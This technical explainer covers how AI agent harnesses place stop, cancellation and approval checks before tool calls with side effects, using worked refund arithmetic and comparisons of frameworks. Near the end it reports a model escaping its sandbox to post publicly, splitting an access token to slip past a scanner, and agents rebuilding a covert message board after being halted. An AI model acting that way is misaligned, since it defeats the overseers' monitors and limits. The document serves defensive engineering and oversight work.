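# Stop and permission checks in AI agent loops before actions with side effects

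## What is an agent loop, and what does it mean to stop one?

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model act as well as write. A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so an agent adds tools, which are ordinary software that can search files, run commands, send emails or charge cards. The *agent loop* is the repeated cycle that passes the model's requests to these tools and the results back to the model. The *harness* is the software around the model that runs this loop. As described in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), it includes the engine that drives the loop, the permission rules, the sandbox that limits what a command can reach, the stored conversation, and the screen a person watches.

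Agents can spend money and delete things, so harnesses include ways to interrupt them, such as a Stop button, an approval prompt, or a time limit. These controls do quite different things, although people call all of them "stopping the agent".

### One pass through the loop

When a request arrives, the harness assembles a prompt from the user's message, its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far, and sends it to the model. The model replies with text, one or more *tool calls*, or both. A tool call is the model's request that the harness run a particular tool with particular arguments. If the reply contains tool calls, the harness runs them, appends the results to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. If the reply contains no tool calls, the loop ends and the user gets the text. A *step* is one request to the model plus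 any tool calls that follow from its reply.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for its agent toolkit, describes an agent fixing failing tests. In the first step, the model requests a shell command that runs the tests, and the harness returns three failures. The model then requests the source file and the test file. In the third step, it requests an edit and another test run, which passes. The fourth reply contains only text, so the loop ends. The loop reached the edit without returning control to anyone. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), which describes OpenAI's coding agent, notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user.

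In Anthropic's toolkit, a "turn" is one round trip, the same as a step, but Bolin and Joshi use the word for everything between the user's message and the return of control. A limit of ten turns in Anthropic's toolkit therefore means ten rounds of tool use, which Bolin would count as part of one turn.

The model picks the tools, the arguments and the moment to finish, but it doesn't execute anything. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the model's output as a structured request that other software then runs, and Joshi gives a matching security rule that the harness should treat the reply as "a request, not a decision". Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, checks the call against the tool's declared input format, looks the tool up in a registry, runs it and turns the outcome into a message for the model. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists permission checks, policy rules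 and human approval among the things a harness may add before the tool runs. A *stop check* can also go between the request and its execution. It is the place in the code where the harness reads the *stop signal* (any instruction from outside the model that a run must pause or end) and either continues or stops.

A refused tool call still produces a result. Some model interfaces reject a conversation in which a tool call has no matching result, so the harness described in *Agentao* (2026) returns explicit messages for denied and cancelled calls. These messages also instruct the model not to attempt a denied action by other means.

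Some tools run on the model provider's own servers, so the builder's harness cannot check those calls before they run. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives the example of web search, where the results come back inside the model's response. A single reply can also contain several tool calls, which the harness may run side by side as *sibling calls*. Anthropic's toolkit can run read-only calls concurrently but runs calls that change something one after another. *Agentao* makes calls wait for each other only when they use the same tool instance, so an email and a payment from one reply could both be under way at once.

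### Side effects and the commit point

A *side effect* is a change that a tool call makes outside the agent, such as a payment, an email or a deleted file. The timing of a stop matters because of side effects. Stopping an agent while the model is generating text loses some tokens, but someone who stops it during a payment needs to know how far the payment got.

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, a July paper that measures the stop controls of six agent frameworks, draws the line at the *commit point*: the moment after which the tool can no longer withdraw the side effect by itself. Take an email. The tool looks up the address, builds the message and connects to a mail server, and a stop during any of this leaves nothing behind. The commit point comes when the tool hands the message off for delivery. After that the agent can send an apology but can't take the message back. (The "undo send"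 button in some mail programs works by delaying the hand-off for a few seconds, which moves the commit point later.)

A card payment typically has two stages. The merchant's software first asks the card issuer to authorise an amount, which reserves the money, and then captures the payment, which takes the money. Khan puts the commit point at the capture request. Before the capture, the tool can usually release the reservation. Afterwards, the customer can get the money back only through a refund, which is a second transaction.

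On this definition, an operator learns little from knowing that a call is running. An *in-flight call*, one that has started but not finished when the stop arrives, may be before or past its commit point. It may have spent minutes in the harness waiting for approval without having done anything, or it may have passed its commit point and still be running because the tool is waiting for the mail server to confirm.

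Tool calls also differ in what a late stop costs:

- Reads, such as a file search or an account lookup, change nothing outside the agent, so a stop that arrives late does little harm.
- Reversible writes, such as an edit to a file under version control or a label on a support ticket, leave something to clean up.
- Irreversible writes, such as a delivered email or a deletion with no backup, leave nothing that a stop can fix.

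The border between the last two is blurry. Khan sets aside effects that a second action can compensate for, since those need different mechanisms. But Khan also groups a captured payment with a delivered email as effects that a later rejection can't undo, although a refund at least partly compensates for the payment.

A harness can't always tell a read from a write by looking at the tool. Anthropic's toolkit classes its shell tool as state-changing, whatever the command, and runs a builder's custom tools one at a time unless the builder marks them as read-only. This caution seems right, because, as Joshi points out, a version-control status command looks like a read, but a repository's configuration can make it run a program chosen by whoever wrote the repository.

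### Six controls that people call "stop"

| Control | Who or what triggers it | Can the run resume? | What people expect of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User cancellation | The person using the agent, or an application on their behalf | Usually not from the same point; the user sends a new request | Nothing new starts, and work under way stops |
| Kill switch | The operator responsible for the agents | Only after the operator lifts it | Every run it covers stops, and no new one starts |
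| Withdrawn permission | Whoever granted the permission, or an administrator | The run carries on without it | No later call succeeds on the strength of the old grant |
| Approval gate | The harness, when a call matches a rule; a person then decides | Yes, after the decision | The action waits, and a rejected action never happens |
| Timeout | A clock | Varies: the model may get an error and continue, or the run may end | The action will not happen after the deadline |
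| Spending cap | A counter of money, tokens or steps | Usually, with a higher limit | Spending ends at or just after the cap |

The distinction builders most often need is between user cancellation and approval gates. In Strands Agents, the cancel function ends the run, which can't be resumed, while interrupts pause the run for human input and let it continue from the same place. Joshi asks that once a run is cancelled, no tool starts, the harness sends no new request to the model, every open approval request closes, and any helper agents the run started stop too. If an approval prompt stays on screen after the user presses Stop, a late click on "Allow" can set off the action the user wanted to prevent.

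A *kill switch* is an operator's control that stops a run, an agent or a whole group of agents. It differs from a Stop button in scope and duration. The cancel signal in Strands Agents clears itself when the run ends, so the agent can take the next request immediately. This is convenient for a user who has changed their mind, but in a kill switch it would mean that a scheduled job or an automatic retry could restart the agent a second later. A kill switch has to stay on until someone turns it off, and the harness has to check it before and during each run.

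Withdrawing a permission doesn't end the run. The harness refuses the calls that needed the permission, and the model, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it couldn't proceed. An operator who wants the agent to stop should not rely on removing one permission, since the agent may find another route to the same result. The withdrawal also has to override any older grants. Joshi lists, as one failure case, an old "always allow" that overrides a newer refusal.

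An approval gate holds an action until a person accepts or rejects it. If nobody answers, the harness can deny the action after a time limit, which lets the agent continue but makes the decision for the person, or it can wait indefinitely. Joshi could see which option was used in five other harnesses and reports that four of them wait indefinitely, though this is based on memory of manual testing, not recorded runs.

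A timeout doesn't always stop a command, though people tend to read "timed out after 30 seconds" as "it didn't happen". Joshi describes two legitimate designs for a command that runs past its deadline. The harness can kill the command, or it can move the command to the background, tell the model so, and track it until it finishes. In the second design, the timeout ends only the waiting, and the side effect may well happen later.

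Spending caps give the weakest guarantees about side effects. Strands Agents checks its step and token limits at the start of each pass, so tools from the previous step always run to completion first, and a run can exceed its token budget before the check fires. Anthropic's toolkit has caps on steps and dollars, both unlimited by default, and an application can resume the session after hitting one. Once spending reaches the dollar cap, the toolkit also starts no new helper agents and stops those still running in the background. These caps work for controlling a bill, but they are a poor substitute for a Stop button because a single step that costs little to run can make a very large payment.

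### What a stop is supposed to guarantee

Khan turns the usual expectations into four clauses, which can be paraphrased as follows:

1. While an approval is pending, no gated action of the run executes.
2. A rejected action never executes.
3. When a run resumes, each action still takes effect at most once.
4. After the caller has seen a cancellation or a timeout, no further side effect of the run lands.

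An action "executes" when it reaches the commit point, so each clause is either true or false for any given run. During a pause, the action has to wait until a person decides, whether that takes two seconds or two hours.

The third clause is there because some frameworks resume a paused run by rerunning the interrupted piece of work from its beginning. If that piece sent an email before it asked for approval, the customer gets the email twice.

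Under the fourth clause, the guarantee starts when the caller *sees* the stop, which may be some time after they pressed the button. A harness with a payment in progress can therefore keep the guarantee by waiting to report the cancellation until the payment has either gone through or failed. The delay is more annoying for the caller, but it makes the report more honest. If the harness reports the cancellation immediately and the payment then goes through, the payment is an *orphaned effect*, a side effect that happens after the caller has been told the run was cancelled.

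The first clause leaves room to argue about what counts as gated. On a narrow reading, only the action that carries the approval rule has to wait. Khan's tests use a wider reading, in which a pause for approval also holds the side effects of sibling calls in the same step. Khan acknowledges that no vendor promises this in a formal specification. The case for the wider reading rests on the names of the controls, practitioner guidance, and framework documentation. For example, the documentation for LangGraph, a widely used framework, describes its pause as halting the whole graph of tasks rather than one branch. A programmer used to concurrent code might find the narrow reading more natural. But an operator who writes "require approval before issuing a refund" isn't thinking about branches, and for that operator Khan's reading seems safer to build for, particularly since none of the six frameworks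 met the full set of clauses in Khan's tests.

The four clauses are deliberately limited. They don't require anyone to decide a pending request, so a harness that held every action forever would satisfy them. They also don't require the harness to undo anything. They cover only approval, rejection, resumption, cancellation and timeouts. A kill switch can apply the fourth clause to many runs at once, but no clause specifically covers withdrawn permissions or spending caps.

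### Cooperative cancellation

The fourth clause is hard to meet because most cancellation is *cooperative*, which means it works only when the running code checks for the signal and acts on it. The idea comes from concurrent programming, where one program runs several threads of work at the same time. Early systems let one thread kill another, but a thread killed halfway through an update could leave shared data half-written. For this reason, Java discouraged its forced stop method in the late 1990s and pointed programmers to a request that the target thread checks for itself. Microsoft's .NET later built the same pattern into a standard "cancellation token". Agent harnesses adopted this approach. *Agentao* passes cancellation tokens to the tools that support them. In the TypeScript version of Strands Agents, a running tool can check the signal between pieces of its work or forward it to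 the network request it is waiting on. A tool that does neither runs to completion before the harness acts on the cancellation. For commands on the same machine, Joshi describes killing the command together with every process it started. This loses partial work but doesn't depend on the tool's cooperation. It can't stop a request that has already reached someone else's server.

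## Where in the loop can a stop be checked, and what does each place miss?

Cancellation is cooperative in the harness, as it is in its tools. The harness can stop only at the points where its code reads the stop signal, and it keeps running between those points. The number of actions that still run after someone presses Stop therefore depends mostly on where the builder put the stop checks.

There are six natural places to check for a stop. In the pseudocode below, `check` reads the current stop signal and ends the run if someone has set it. The payment service doesn't control the loop, so there `check` refuses the refund instead.

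```
handle(request):
    check("entry")
    conversation = prepare(request)
    repeat:
        check("model request")
        reply = ask_model(conversation)
        if reply has no tool calls:
            return reply.text
        check("batch")
        for each call in reply.tool_calls:
            check("call")
            result = run_tool(call)
            add result to conversation

refund_tool(payment, amount):
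    check("inside tool")
    return payment_service.refund(payment, amount)

payment_service.refund(payment, amount):
    as one indivisible operation:
        check("commit")
        move the money
```

| Place | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Request entry | A kill switch that was already on when the request arrived | Every stop that arrives during the run |
| Before each model request | Stops that arrived during the previous step | All the calls in the reply that the model is about to write |
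| After the reply, before its batch of calls | Stops that arrived while the model was working | Stops that arrive while the batch is running |
| Before each tool call | Every stop that arrives before that call starts | Calls already running |
| Inside a long tool | Stops that arrive between pieces of the tool's work | Pieces already committed, and tools whose work has no pieces |
| At the service that commits the effect | Every stop that reaches the service before the commit point | Effects that go through some other service |

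### From the entry to the service

Most web software already has an entry check, where the server verifies that the caller may make a request before work begins. If the check also reads a kill switch, it keeps new runs from starting, but it doesn't stop a run already in progress. A builder can also bypass it by accident. For example, a run that the harness restores from a saved state after a crash doesn't arrive as a new request, so it may skip the check and resume while the kill switch is on.

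InstructorPHP's *Stop Conditions*, part of the documentation for a PHP agent toolkit, describes a loop that checks for cancellation before the run begins and before each step. The documentation calls these points "safe checkpoints", which seems fair, because between steps no tool is partway through its work and every call has a result. A model request or tool that is already running finishes before the run stops. The toolkit also lets a hook (a builder's own code that runs at a fixed point in the loop) override stop signals, for example to summarise a long conversation and continue after a step limit. A builder using this feature should make sure it can't also override a person pressing Stop.

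The check before the model request is the last check in the harness that can prevent calls to tools that run on the model provider's servers.

Checking again after the model replies is useful because a stop may well arrive during the seconds the model takes to answer. The harness can then discard the whole batch of calls. Some harnesses start read-only calls before the reply is complete, which Joshi describes as a common way to save time. The check comes too late to stop those calls, but they change nothing.

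A bigger weakness of a batch check is that its result can go out of date while the batch runs. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives an example involving permissions. Five models each put two writes to a support ticket into one reply, and a person approved both for version 7 of the ticket. The first write advanced the version, so the approval for the second was out of date even though nobody outside the agent had changed anything. LangChain, a framework for building agents, still applied the second write in all five runs. A check on the whole batch would have passed both writes, since both were valid when the batch began.

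A check before each call avoids this, provided it is the last thing the harness does before starting the tool. If the harness reads the stop signal and then shows an approval prompt, the reading could be ten minutes old by the time the person clicks "Allow".

Frameworks differ in where they let a builder put such a check. *Airlock* (2026), a paper on containing damage in multi-agent systems, lists a hook before each tool call in CrewAI, a filter on function calls in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, and tool approvals in OpenAI's Agents SDK. It lists no equivalent for the operator in A2A, a protocol that agents use to hand tasks to each other. The operator can request that a task be cancelled, and the receiving agent can reject it, but the operator can't block an individual side effect. Once a harness hands over a task through A2A, its per-call checks no longer cover what the other agent does.

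A check inside a tool helps when the tool works in steps. For example, a tool that deletes 500 files can check for a stop signal between files. Khan tested this on Temporal, an engine for long-running workflows that delivers cancellations through "heartbeats", the progress reports a running job sends to the server. A job that sent heartbeats received the cancellation and committed nothing. The same job without heartbeats committed its side effect after the run had been reported to the caller as cancelled. A tool that sends one request and waits for the answer is harder to stop, because it has nothing useful to check after sending the request.

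The last place to check is the service that commits the effect. An April 2026 essay on the engineering blog tianpan.co proposes splitting each tool into a prepare stage and a commit stage. The tool composes the email or opens the database transaction, and commits only if its permission is still valid at that moment. Pressing Stop cancels the permission, so anything prepared but not committed never takes effect. The essay offers no measurements, and it acknowledges that someone has to build the two stages into every tool. The service also has to learn about the stop, which is feasible for a company's own database, but an outside payment provider is unlikely to check whether a customer has stopped their agent.

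### Forty refunds and one stop

Suppose an agent makes 40 refunds in 10 steps. Each step starts with a model request that takes 4 seconds, followed by four refunds, one after another, that take 1 second each. A step therefore takes 8 seconds and the whole run takes 80. The refund tool sends its request to the payment service immediately and spends the rest of the second waiting for an answer.

The operator presses Stop at 21.5 seconds. The third step began at 16 seconds, the model's reply arrived at 20, the ninth refund ran from 20 to 21, and the tenth started at 21. So nine refunds are complete, one is under way and 30 haven't started.

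With only an entry check, the agent issues all 30 refunds, continuing for almost a minute after the stop. A check before each model request lets refunds 11 and 12 start, then ends the run at 24 seconds. A check after each reply also lets those two start. Used alone, it also wastes a model request, because the harness requests a fourth reply and discards it at 28 seconds. With a check before each tool call, the harness reads the stop signal at 22 seconds and starts nothing more.

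None of these helps with the tenth refund. Its request left the harness half a second before the stop, so a check inside the tool also comes too late. Only the payment service can still refuse the refund, provided the money hasn't moved yet.

The stop at 21.5 seconds happens to flatter the check before each model request. If the operator is equally likely to press Stop at any moment in the 80 seconds, the averages are as follows:

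| Check | Refunds that start after a stop at 21.5 s | Average over all stop times | Longest time between the check and a refund it allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry only | 30 | 20.75 | 80 s |
| Before each model request | 2 | 2.75 | 8 s |
| After each reply | 2 | 0.75 | 4 s |
| Before each call | 0 | 0 | 1 s |

Most of the benefit comes from checking at any point after entry, which cuts the average from about 21 refunds to about 3. Checking after the reply does better than checking before the model request because half of each step is spent waiting for the model, and a stop that arrives during that wait still prevents the whole batch. It can make sense to have both, since the check before the request avoids generating a reply that won't be used. Checking every call removes the last 0.75 of a refund, which can be the part that matters when actions are irreversible. Much more would also be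 at stake in a batch of 20 deletions than in a batch of four refunds.

#### If the four refunds start together

Running the four refunds in parallel shortens each step to 5 seconds and the whole run to 50 seconds. Checking each call then has no advantage over checking the batch, because all four checks happen at almost the same time.

If the operator presses Stop at the same point in the work, halfway through the third batch, the stop now comes at 14.5 seconds. Refunds 9 to 12 are all under way, and only the payment service can still refuse any of them. An entry check alone lets 28 more refunds start, while any of the three later checks in the loop prevents all 28. If the operator instead presses Stop at 21.5 seconds, the agent has finished 16 refunds and is waiting for the model's fifth reply. The harness has already passed the check before the model request, so that check can't prevent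 four more refunds from starting at 24 seconds. A check on the batch or on each call prevents all four.

Running calls in parallel makes the agent faster, but it also means more refunds are likely to be under way when a stop arrives. At a random moment, an average of 0.8 refunds are under way, compared with 0.5 when they run in sequence, and the worst case rises from one to four. For refunds, being able to stop between calls seems worth the extra 30 seconds that a sequential run takes.

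Khan found the same boundary in a real framework, though with an approval pause instead of a stop. He ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph, which executes tasks in rounds and runs the tasks within a round in parallel. When one task paused for approval, all 577 side effects from parallel tasks in the same round still went ahead. The pause did keep the next round from starting, so none of the 331 parallel side effects due in later rounds happened.

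### The choice in Joshi's card S2

Joshi's harness paper of November 2026 sets out each design decision as a "card", with the options, a rule that should hold whichever option the builder picks, and the cases that tend to break it. Card S2 covers stopping. On when to check, it gives two options:

- "once per step (cheap; a tool can slip through)"
- "before every tool start and every new request (closes the race; more checks)"

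In the refund example, checking once per step lets two refunds through, or four if the stop is badly timed, so "a tool can slip through" slightly understates the problem.

The card presents these options as a trade-off, but its own rule that nothing new starts after a stop seems to exclude checking only once per step. A harness that does this can't follow the rule if a stop arrives between two calls in the same step, or while the model is writing a reply that contains calls. This lower-overhead option suits only builders who are willing to break the rule or whose tools have no significant side effects.

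Reading the stop signal before starting a tool closes the race for calls that haven't started, but only if the harness does both as a single action that an incoming stop can't interrupt. Otherwise, a stop can arrive in the few milliseconds between the two steps, and the tool will still start. Combining the steps is easy enough inside one program, but it doesn't help with calls already running, which the card handles separately.

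The evidence behind the card is modest. Joshi tested the rule only on his own harness, with a scripted stand-in for the model, and didn't measure how often a tool runs in practice when it should have been stopped, or how much overhead the additional checks add. The recommendation rests mainly on its logic, which the refund arithmetic supports.

### Complete mediation

The second option applies *complete mediation*, a principle from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The paper lists eight design principles for protecting shared computers, and this one requires that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder called it the primary underpinning of a protection system. They wanted it to hold during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, so it also covers the run that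 resumes after a crash without passing the entry check.

They also wrote that designers should be sceptical of proposals to save time by checking once and remembering the answer, and that if authority changes, the system has to update every remembered answer. An entry check relies on a remembered answer, because the harness checks once whether the run may proceed and then uses that result for 40 refunds.

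Saltzer and Schroeder also saw that stopping something halfway is difficult. If a file's owner withdraws a user's access while the user has it open, letting the user finish may be unacceptable, because the owner may have just realised the file is sensitive. Cutting the user off immediately may cause severe disruption. They left this open, and I think nobody should expect a general answer for agents either, because an interrupted batch of refunds is easy to resume, while an interrupted database migration may leave the database in an inconsistent state.

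Complete mediation also requires that no path lead around the check. A harness can check its refund tool perfectly and still fail if the agent can call the payment service directly from a shell. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a paper on combining security controls for agents, lists the usual ways around: alternative names for a tool, direct calls to a service's programming library, browser automation, shell commands, remote agents and recovery paths. It recommends that reviewers test which effects an agent can reach, since a list of registered tools won't show all of them. In one test of the paper's prototype, an effect that took an unchecked alternative path committed immediately, although every cryptographic check on the normal path was still working.

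### The gap between time of check and time of use

Even a harness that checks every call on every path can act on a check result that is no longer true. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, because the condition changes between the check and the action. In a classic example, a program verifies that it may write to a file, and an attacker swaps the file for another before the write. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, trace the idea to work by Bishop and Dilger in 1996 and apply it to agents, where the gap lies between one tool call and the next. They judged that 56 of 66 tasks from an existing test suite for agents contained a possible gap, with one call reading something and a later call assuming it hadn't changed.

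For a stop, the condition to check is that nobody has stopped the run. The harness relies on the result for up to 80 seconds with an entry check and up to 1 second with a check before each call (last column of the refund table). Checking later shortens this gap but can't remove it as long as reading the signal and moving the money are two separate operations, because a stop can arrive between them.

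The gap between checking the stop signal and moving the money disappears when the service does both as one operation. Suppose the payment service must take a lock before it reads the signal and keep the lock until the money has moved, and setting the signal requires the same lock. Then either the stop gets the lock first and the service refuses the refund, or the refund gets it first and the stop takes effect after the money has moved. In the second case the refund still happens, but the service can record that it came before the stop, so the harness can report it correctly.

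Databases and web services have long had tools for this. A *compare-and-swap* writes a new value only if the old one is still what the caller expects. Similarly, the If-Match header makes a web request's change conditional on the resource's version. Both work best when the condition concerns the same record as the write. A stop signal is usually stored elsewhere, such as in a table of runs, so a conditional write on the refund record alone wouldn't check it. The refund transaction has to lock the signal's record as well.

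#### What the experiments found

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this on the PostgreSQL database. They scripted sixteen infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting a role, and had a second program make its changes between the check and the write. With no check, 45.5% of 3,520 decisions produced an unsafe write. The figure was the same with a check followed by a separate write, because every harmful change arrived after the check. When the database evaluated the conditions as part of the write, there were no unsafe writes.

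The 45.5% reflects the mix of harmful and harmless changes in the experimenters' script. Because they forced the timing, it isn't an estimate of how often this goes wrong in real systems. The zero covers only the conditions that the builder had declared, and an atomic check can still miss hazards outside them. When Zheng and colleagues added five such hazards, all five got past the check that had performed best.

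In one set of tests by Santos-Grueiro, an approval service held the permission and a separate ticket service held the record to be changed. An If-Match check on the ticket's version let the write through after the approval had been withdrawn, because the ticket itself hadn't changed. Asking the approval service again just before the write caught approvals withdrawn before that second check but missed every one withdrawn after it. A payment service that checks only whether the account has changed would likewise pay out for a run that someone had stopped a minute earlier.

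When two services are involved, neither can lock the other's records in the ordinary way. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, which is a permission that the approval service issues for one exact action. It works once and expires soon, and the ticket service uses it up in the same operation as the write. This design blocked the write in both of the cases above, because the approval service wouldn't issue a reservation for an approval that was no longer valid. But once issued, a reservation stays valid until it expires, even if someone withdraws the approval, so a gap remains that can last as long as the reservation does. Removing that gap would require reservations that the approval service can cancel, or a commit that both services carry out together.

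#### Is a short gap good enough?

Lilienthal and Hong shortened the average gap between reading and acting from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds by fusing two tools into one, so that the agent no longer consults the model between the two steps. They describe the fused tool as atomic, but it isn't strictly so, because another program can still write something in 0.07 seconds.

Whether that matters depends on how the stop or change is timed. A person pressing Stop doesn't aim for a particular millisecond, so shrinking the gap to a twenty-fourth of its length reduces the chance that their stop falls into it by about the same factor. That is probably good enough for most actions. But an attacker who can watch the agent and time a change may need only a gap of 0.07 seconds. Changes that the agent itself triggers, like the first ticket write that invalidated the second, are also a problem because they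 fall into the gap every time.

There is little research on how often such gaps cause harm in deployed agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, counted two papers on the problem. One was by Lilienthal and Hong, and the other found the same race condition in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

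### When an entry check is enough

Checking only at the entry is sometimes a reasonable choice. Saltzer and Schroeder said that their principles weren't absolute rules and served best as warnings. Another of their eight principles is to keep the mechanism as small and simple as possible, and a single check is easier to review than checks scattered through a loop.

An entry check works best when requests are short. If the agent answers in two seconds with at most one tool call, hardly anyone could press Stop in time, and a check in the middle would rarely catch anything. An entry check also works well for a series of short requests. If the 40 refunds arrived as 40 separate requests, each with its own entry check, and the harness handled them one at a time, at most one more refund would start after someone used the kill switch. The entry check is weak in the original example because a single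 request covers all 40 refunds.

A late stop also does little harm when the agent is using read-only tools and the user has simply changed their mind. It wastes some tokens and a few seconds. A late stop is more serious when it is meant to protect confidential information, because an agent that keeps reading customer files after someone has withdrawn its access does harm even if it changes no records.

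Finally, the agent may do all its work in one database transaction, so that nothing takes effect until a single commit at the end. Stopping halfway then prevents no more side effects than stopping at the end, and for something like a transfer between two accounts, stopping after the first half would be worse than finishing or never starting. If the transaction takes more than a few seconds, though, one more check as part of the commit adds very little overhead and lets the operator cancel everything up to the last moment.

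All three cases depend on facts about the tools that can change without anyone touching the stop code. An entry check is fine for a read-only support agent, but another team might later add a refund tool. No test would fail, yet the agent could then make 40 refunds behind an entry check designed for searches. For that reason, I'd have the harness register a tool with side effects only if a check runs before each call.

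## How does a stop take effect at the next step, and what becomes of calls already running?

A check before each call prevents the next call only if the stop signal has already reached the harness, and it can't stop a call that is already running. Delivering the signal and dealing with running calls can both take much longer than the check.

### Where the time goes

The delay between an agent going wrong and its last side effect has four parts:

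- Detection lasts until a person, a monitor or a clock decides to stop the run.
- Delivery lasts until that decision reaches the process running the loop.
- The wait for a stop check lasts until the harness next reads the signal.
- Completion lasts until every call that started before that check has finished or died.

These intervals are D, L, W and C, with W and C both counted from when the signal arrives. No new call starts after D + L + W. Because W and C overlap, no more side effects land after D + L + max(W, C). A harness that runs calls one at a time is often waiting for a call when the stop arrives, and it reads the signal when that call ends.

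Suppose the agent in the earlier 40-refund example first pays the wrong customer with refund 9, which finishes at 21 seconds. The operator notices, spends six seconds making sure, and presses Stop at 27 seconds. Refunds 10, 11 and 12 go out while the operator is detecting the error. The stop signal arrives 0.3 seconds after the press, while the model is still writing its next reply, and the harness ends the run at 28 seconds without another refund.

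Now suppose the harness keeps a local copy of the stop signal and refreshes it every 10 seconds, at 25 and 35 seconds. It still checks before every call, but it reads an old value, so refunds 13 to 16 go out too. Caching the signal to save time loses most of the benefit of checking before every call.

### How the signal reaches the loop

In a terminal program, Ctrl-C goes almost directly from the operating system to the harness. This is fast and needs no protocol, but the signal includes no reason for the stop. Joshi compares Ctrl-C with a typed request that jumps ahead of queued messages and names whoever stopped the run, which lets the harness explain the stop later. In a web product, a click to stop the run goes to a server, which has to find the process running that conversation.

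A kill switch is often a flag in shared storage, because the switch has to reach many processes at once. InstructorPHP lets a builder read the cancellation from a database flag, a key in a shared cache, a web endpoint or an operating-system signal, and limit it to one agent, run or session. A timeout is simpler. In an example from Strands Agents' *Agent Loop*, a second thread sleeps for 30 seconds and then calls the same cancel function that a Stop button would. A timeout has no detection delay, but it fires regardless of whether a payment is halfway through.

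*Airlock* measured the delivery of control commands to agents spread over three sites. In pilot runs, 99% of commands were confirmed within 187 to 329 milliseconds, depending on the site. In the main runs, the busiest site took 2.3 seconds to reach 99%. That delay was short enough for the paper's smart-home test, where the first harmful lamp command that a stop could still prevent came a median of 7.6 seconds after a late alert, but it would be too long for an agent that makes a refund every second.

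Delivering a stop command quickly also doesn't help if the controller can't identify which agents to stop. In a stress test with 63 agents, the sites typically confirmed a command in about 40 milliseconds, but the central coordinator was tens of seconds behind in reading their activity logs. Harmful effects occurred after the alert in 21 of 22 runs. A kill switch that stops every agent avoids this problem, but it also stops the healthy ones.

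A stop should end the loop as well as clear its queue. In *Airlock*'s workflow tests, the agents had issued only 1 of the 76 harmful effects that were still preventable when a late alert arrived. The other 75 would have come from work the agents hadn't done yet, so cancelling queued calls alone would not have prevented them.

### When a monitor presses Stop

Nobody watches an agent that works for days, so detection has to be at least partly automatic. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a monitor built after problems with an internal model designed for very long tasks. In one case, the model had instructions to post results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then opened a public pull request on GitHub (a proposed change that anyone can read). In another, a scanner blocked a command because it contained an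 access token, so the model split the token in two and reassembled it while the program ran.

OpenAI argues that a check on individual actions has trouble catching such a sequence because each step can look acceptable on its own. The company paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews everything the model has done so far in the session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

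To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI doesn't report a catch rate, false-alarm rate or reaction time. Reaction time matters because a monitor that takes a minute could interrupt an hour-long search for a sandbox hole but might be too slow to stop a single bad payment. The design also leaves the decision to the user, who can clear a false alarm quickly but is the person most eager to see the task finished.

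An alert is useful only if it leads to a stop that covers later runs as well as current ones. In the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face, monitoring had flagged unusual activity earlier, according to *Airlock*, but its significance wasn't apparent and the run continued. The agents were using a shared software repository as a message board. Halting the experiments and wiping the repository didn't end this communication, because newly started agents built another board within two days.

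### What the frameworks do with a cancel

To stop an agent, Strands Agents sets a signal that the loop checks at fixed points, and the TypeScript version has more of these points than the Python version. The Python version checks while the model's reply is streaming in and before it runs tools. The TypeScript version also checks at the start of each pass and between tools that run in sequence. If the operator stops the refund agent at 21.5 seconds, the TypeScript version skips refunds 11 and 12. Going by the documented checkpoints, the Python version would run both and then discard the next reply. A team that ports an agent from one language to the other could change how its Stop button works without noticing.

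AgentScope, another Python framework, has no such list of checkpoints. It relies on Python's task cancellation, which raises an error inside the agent wherever it is waiting for the model or a tool. An agent that has paused for a person's confirmation needs a separate interrupt event. That event does nothing if the agent isn't paused, so a Stop button has to work in both states, even if the agent switches between them just as the person clicks.

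Eino, a framework for the Go language, lets the caller choose how patient the cancellation should be. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* describes three modes: immediately, after the current model call, or after the current tool calls. A caller can also combine the last two, so that the agent stops at whichever point comes first. Read literally and without a timeout, the modes would affect the refund agent as follows:

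| Mode | Stop at 21.5 s, during refund 10 | Stop at 25.5 s, while the model is replying |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Ends at once and interrupts refund 10 | Ends at once and loses the reply |
| After the model call | Refunds 11 and 12 run; ends at 28 s | No more refunds; ends at 28 s |
| After the tool calls | Refunds 11 and 12 run; ends at 24 s | Refunds 13 to 16 run; ends at 32 s |
| Whichever comes first | Refunds 11 and 12 run; ends at 24 s | No more refunds; ends at 28 s |

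CloudWeGo recommends waiting for the tool calls to finish in order to make sure that side effects are complete. But if the stop arrives while the model is replying, this mode lets a new batch of side effects start, which the combined mode avoids.

A stuck tool could keep the agent from ever reaching a safe point, so CloudWeGo advises always setting a timeout, after which Eino cancels immediately. With the five-second timeout in CloudWeGo's example, a stop at 25.5 seconds in the after-the-tool-calls mode would let refunds 13 and 14 finish and then interrupt refund 15 halfway. The timeout therefore needs to be long enough for a normal batch to finish, or the harness needs a way to find out what happened to the interrupted call.

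Eino also reports whether the cancellation succeeded at a safe point, escalated after the timeout, or came too late because the agent had already finished. This is more useful than a plain "cancelled", since an agent that finished first may have made all 40 refunds. In Eino's mode for long-running services, however, the plain stop command waits for the current turn to end, and a turn is a whole agent run. To stop partway through, the operator must request the graceful or immediate variant.

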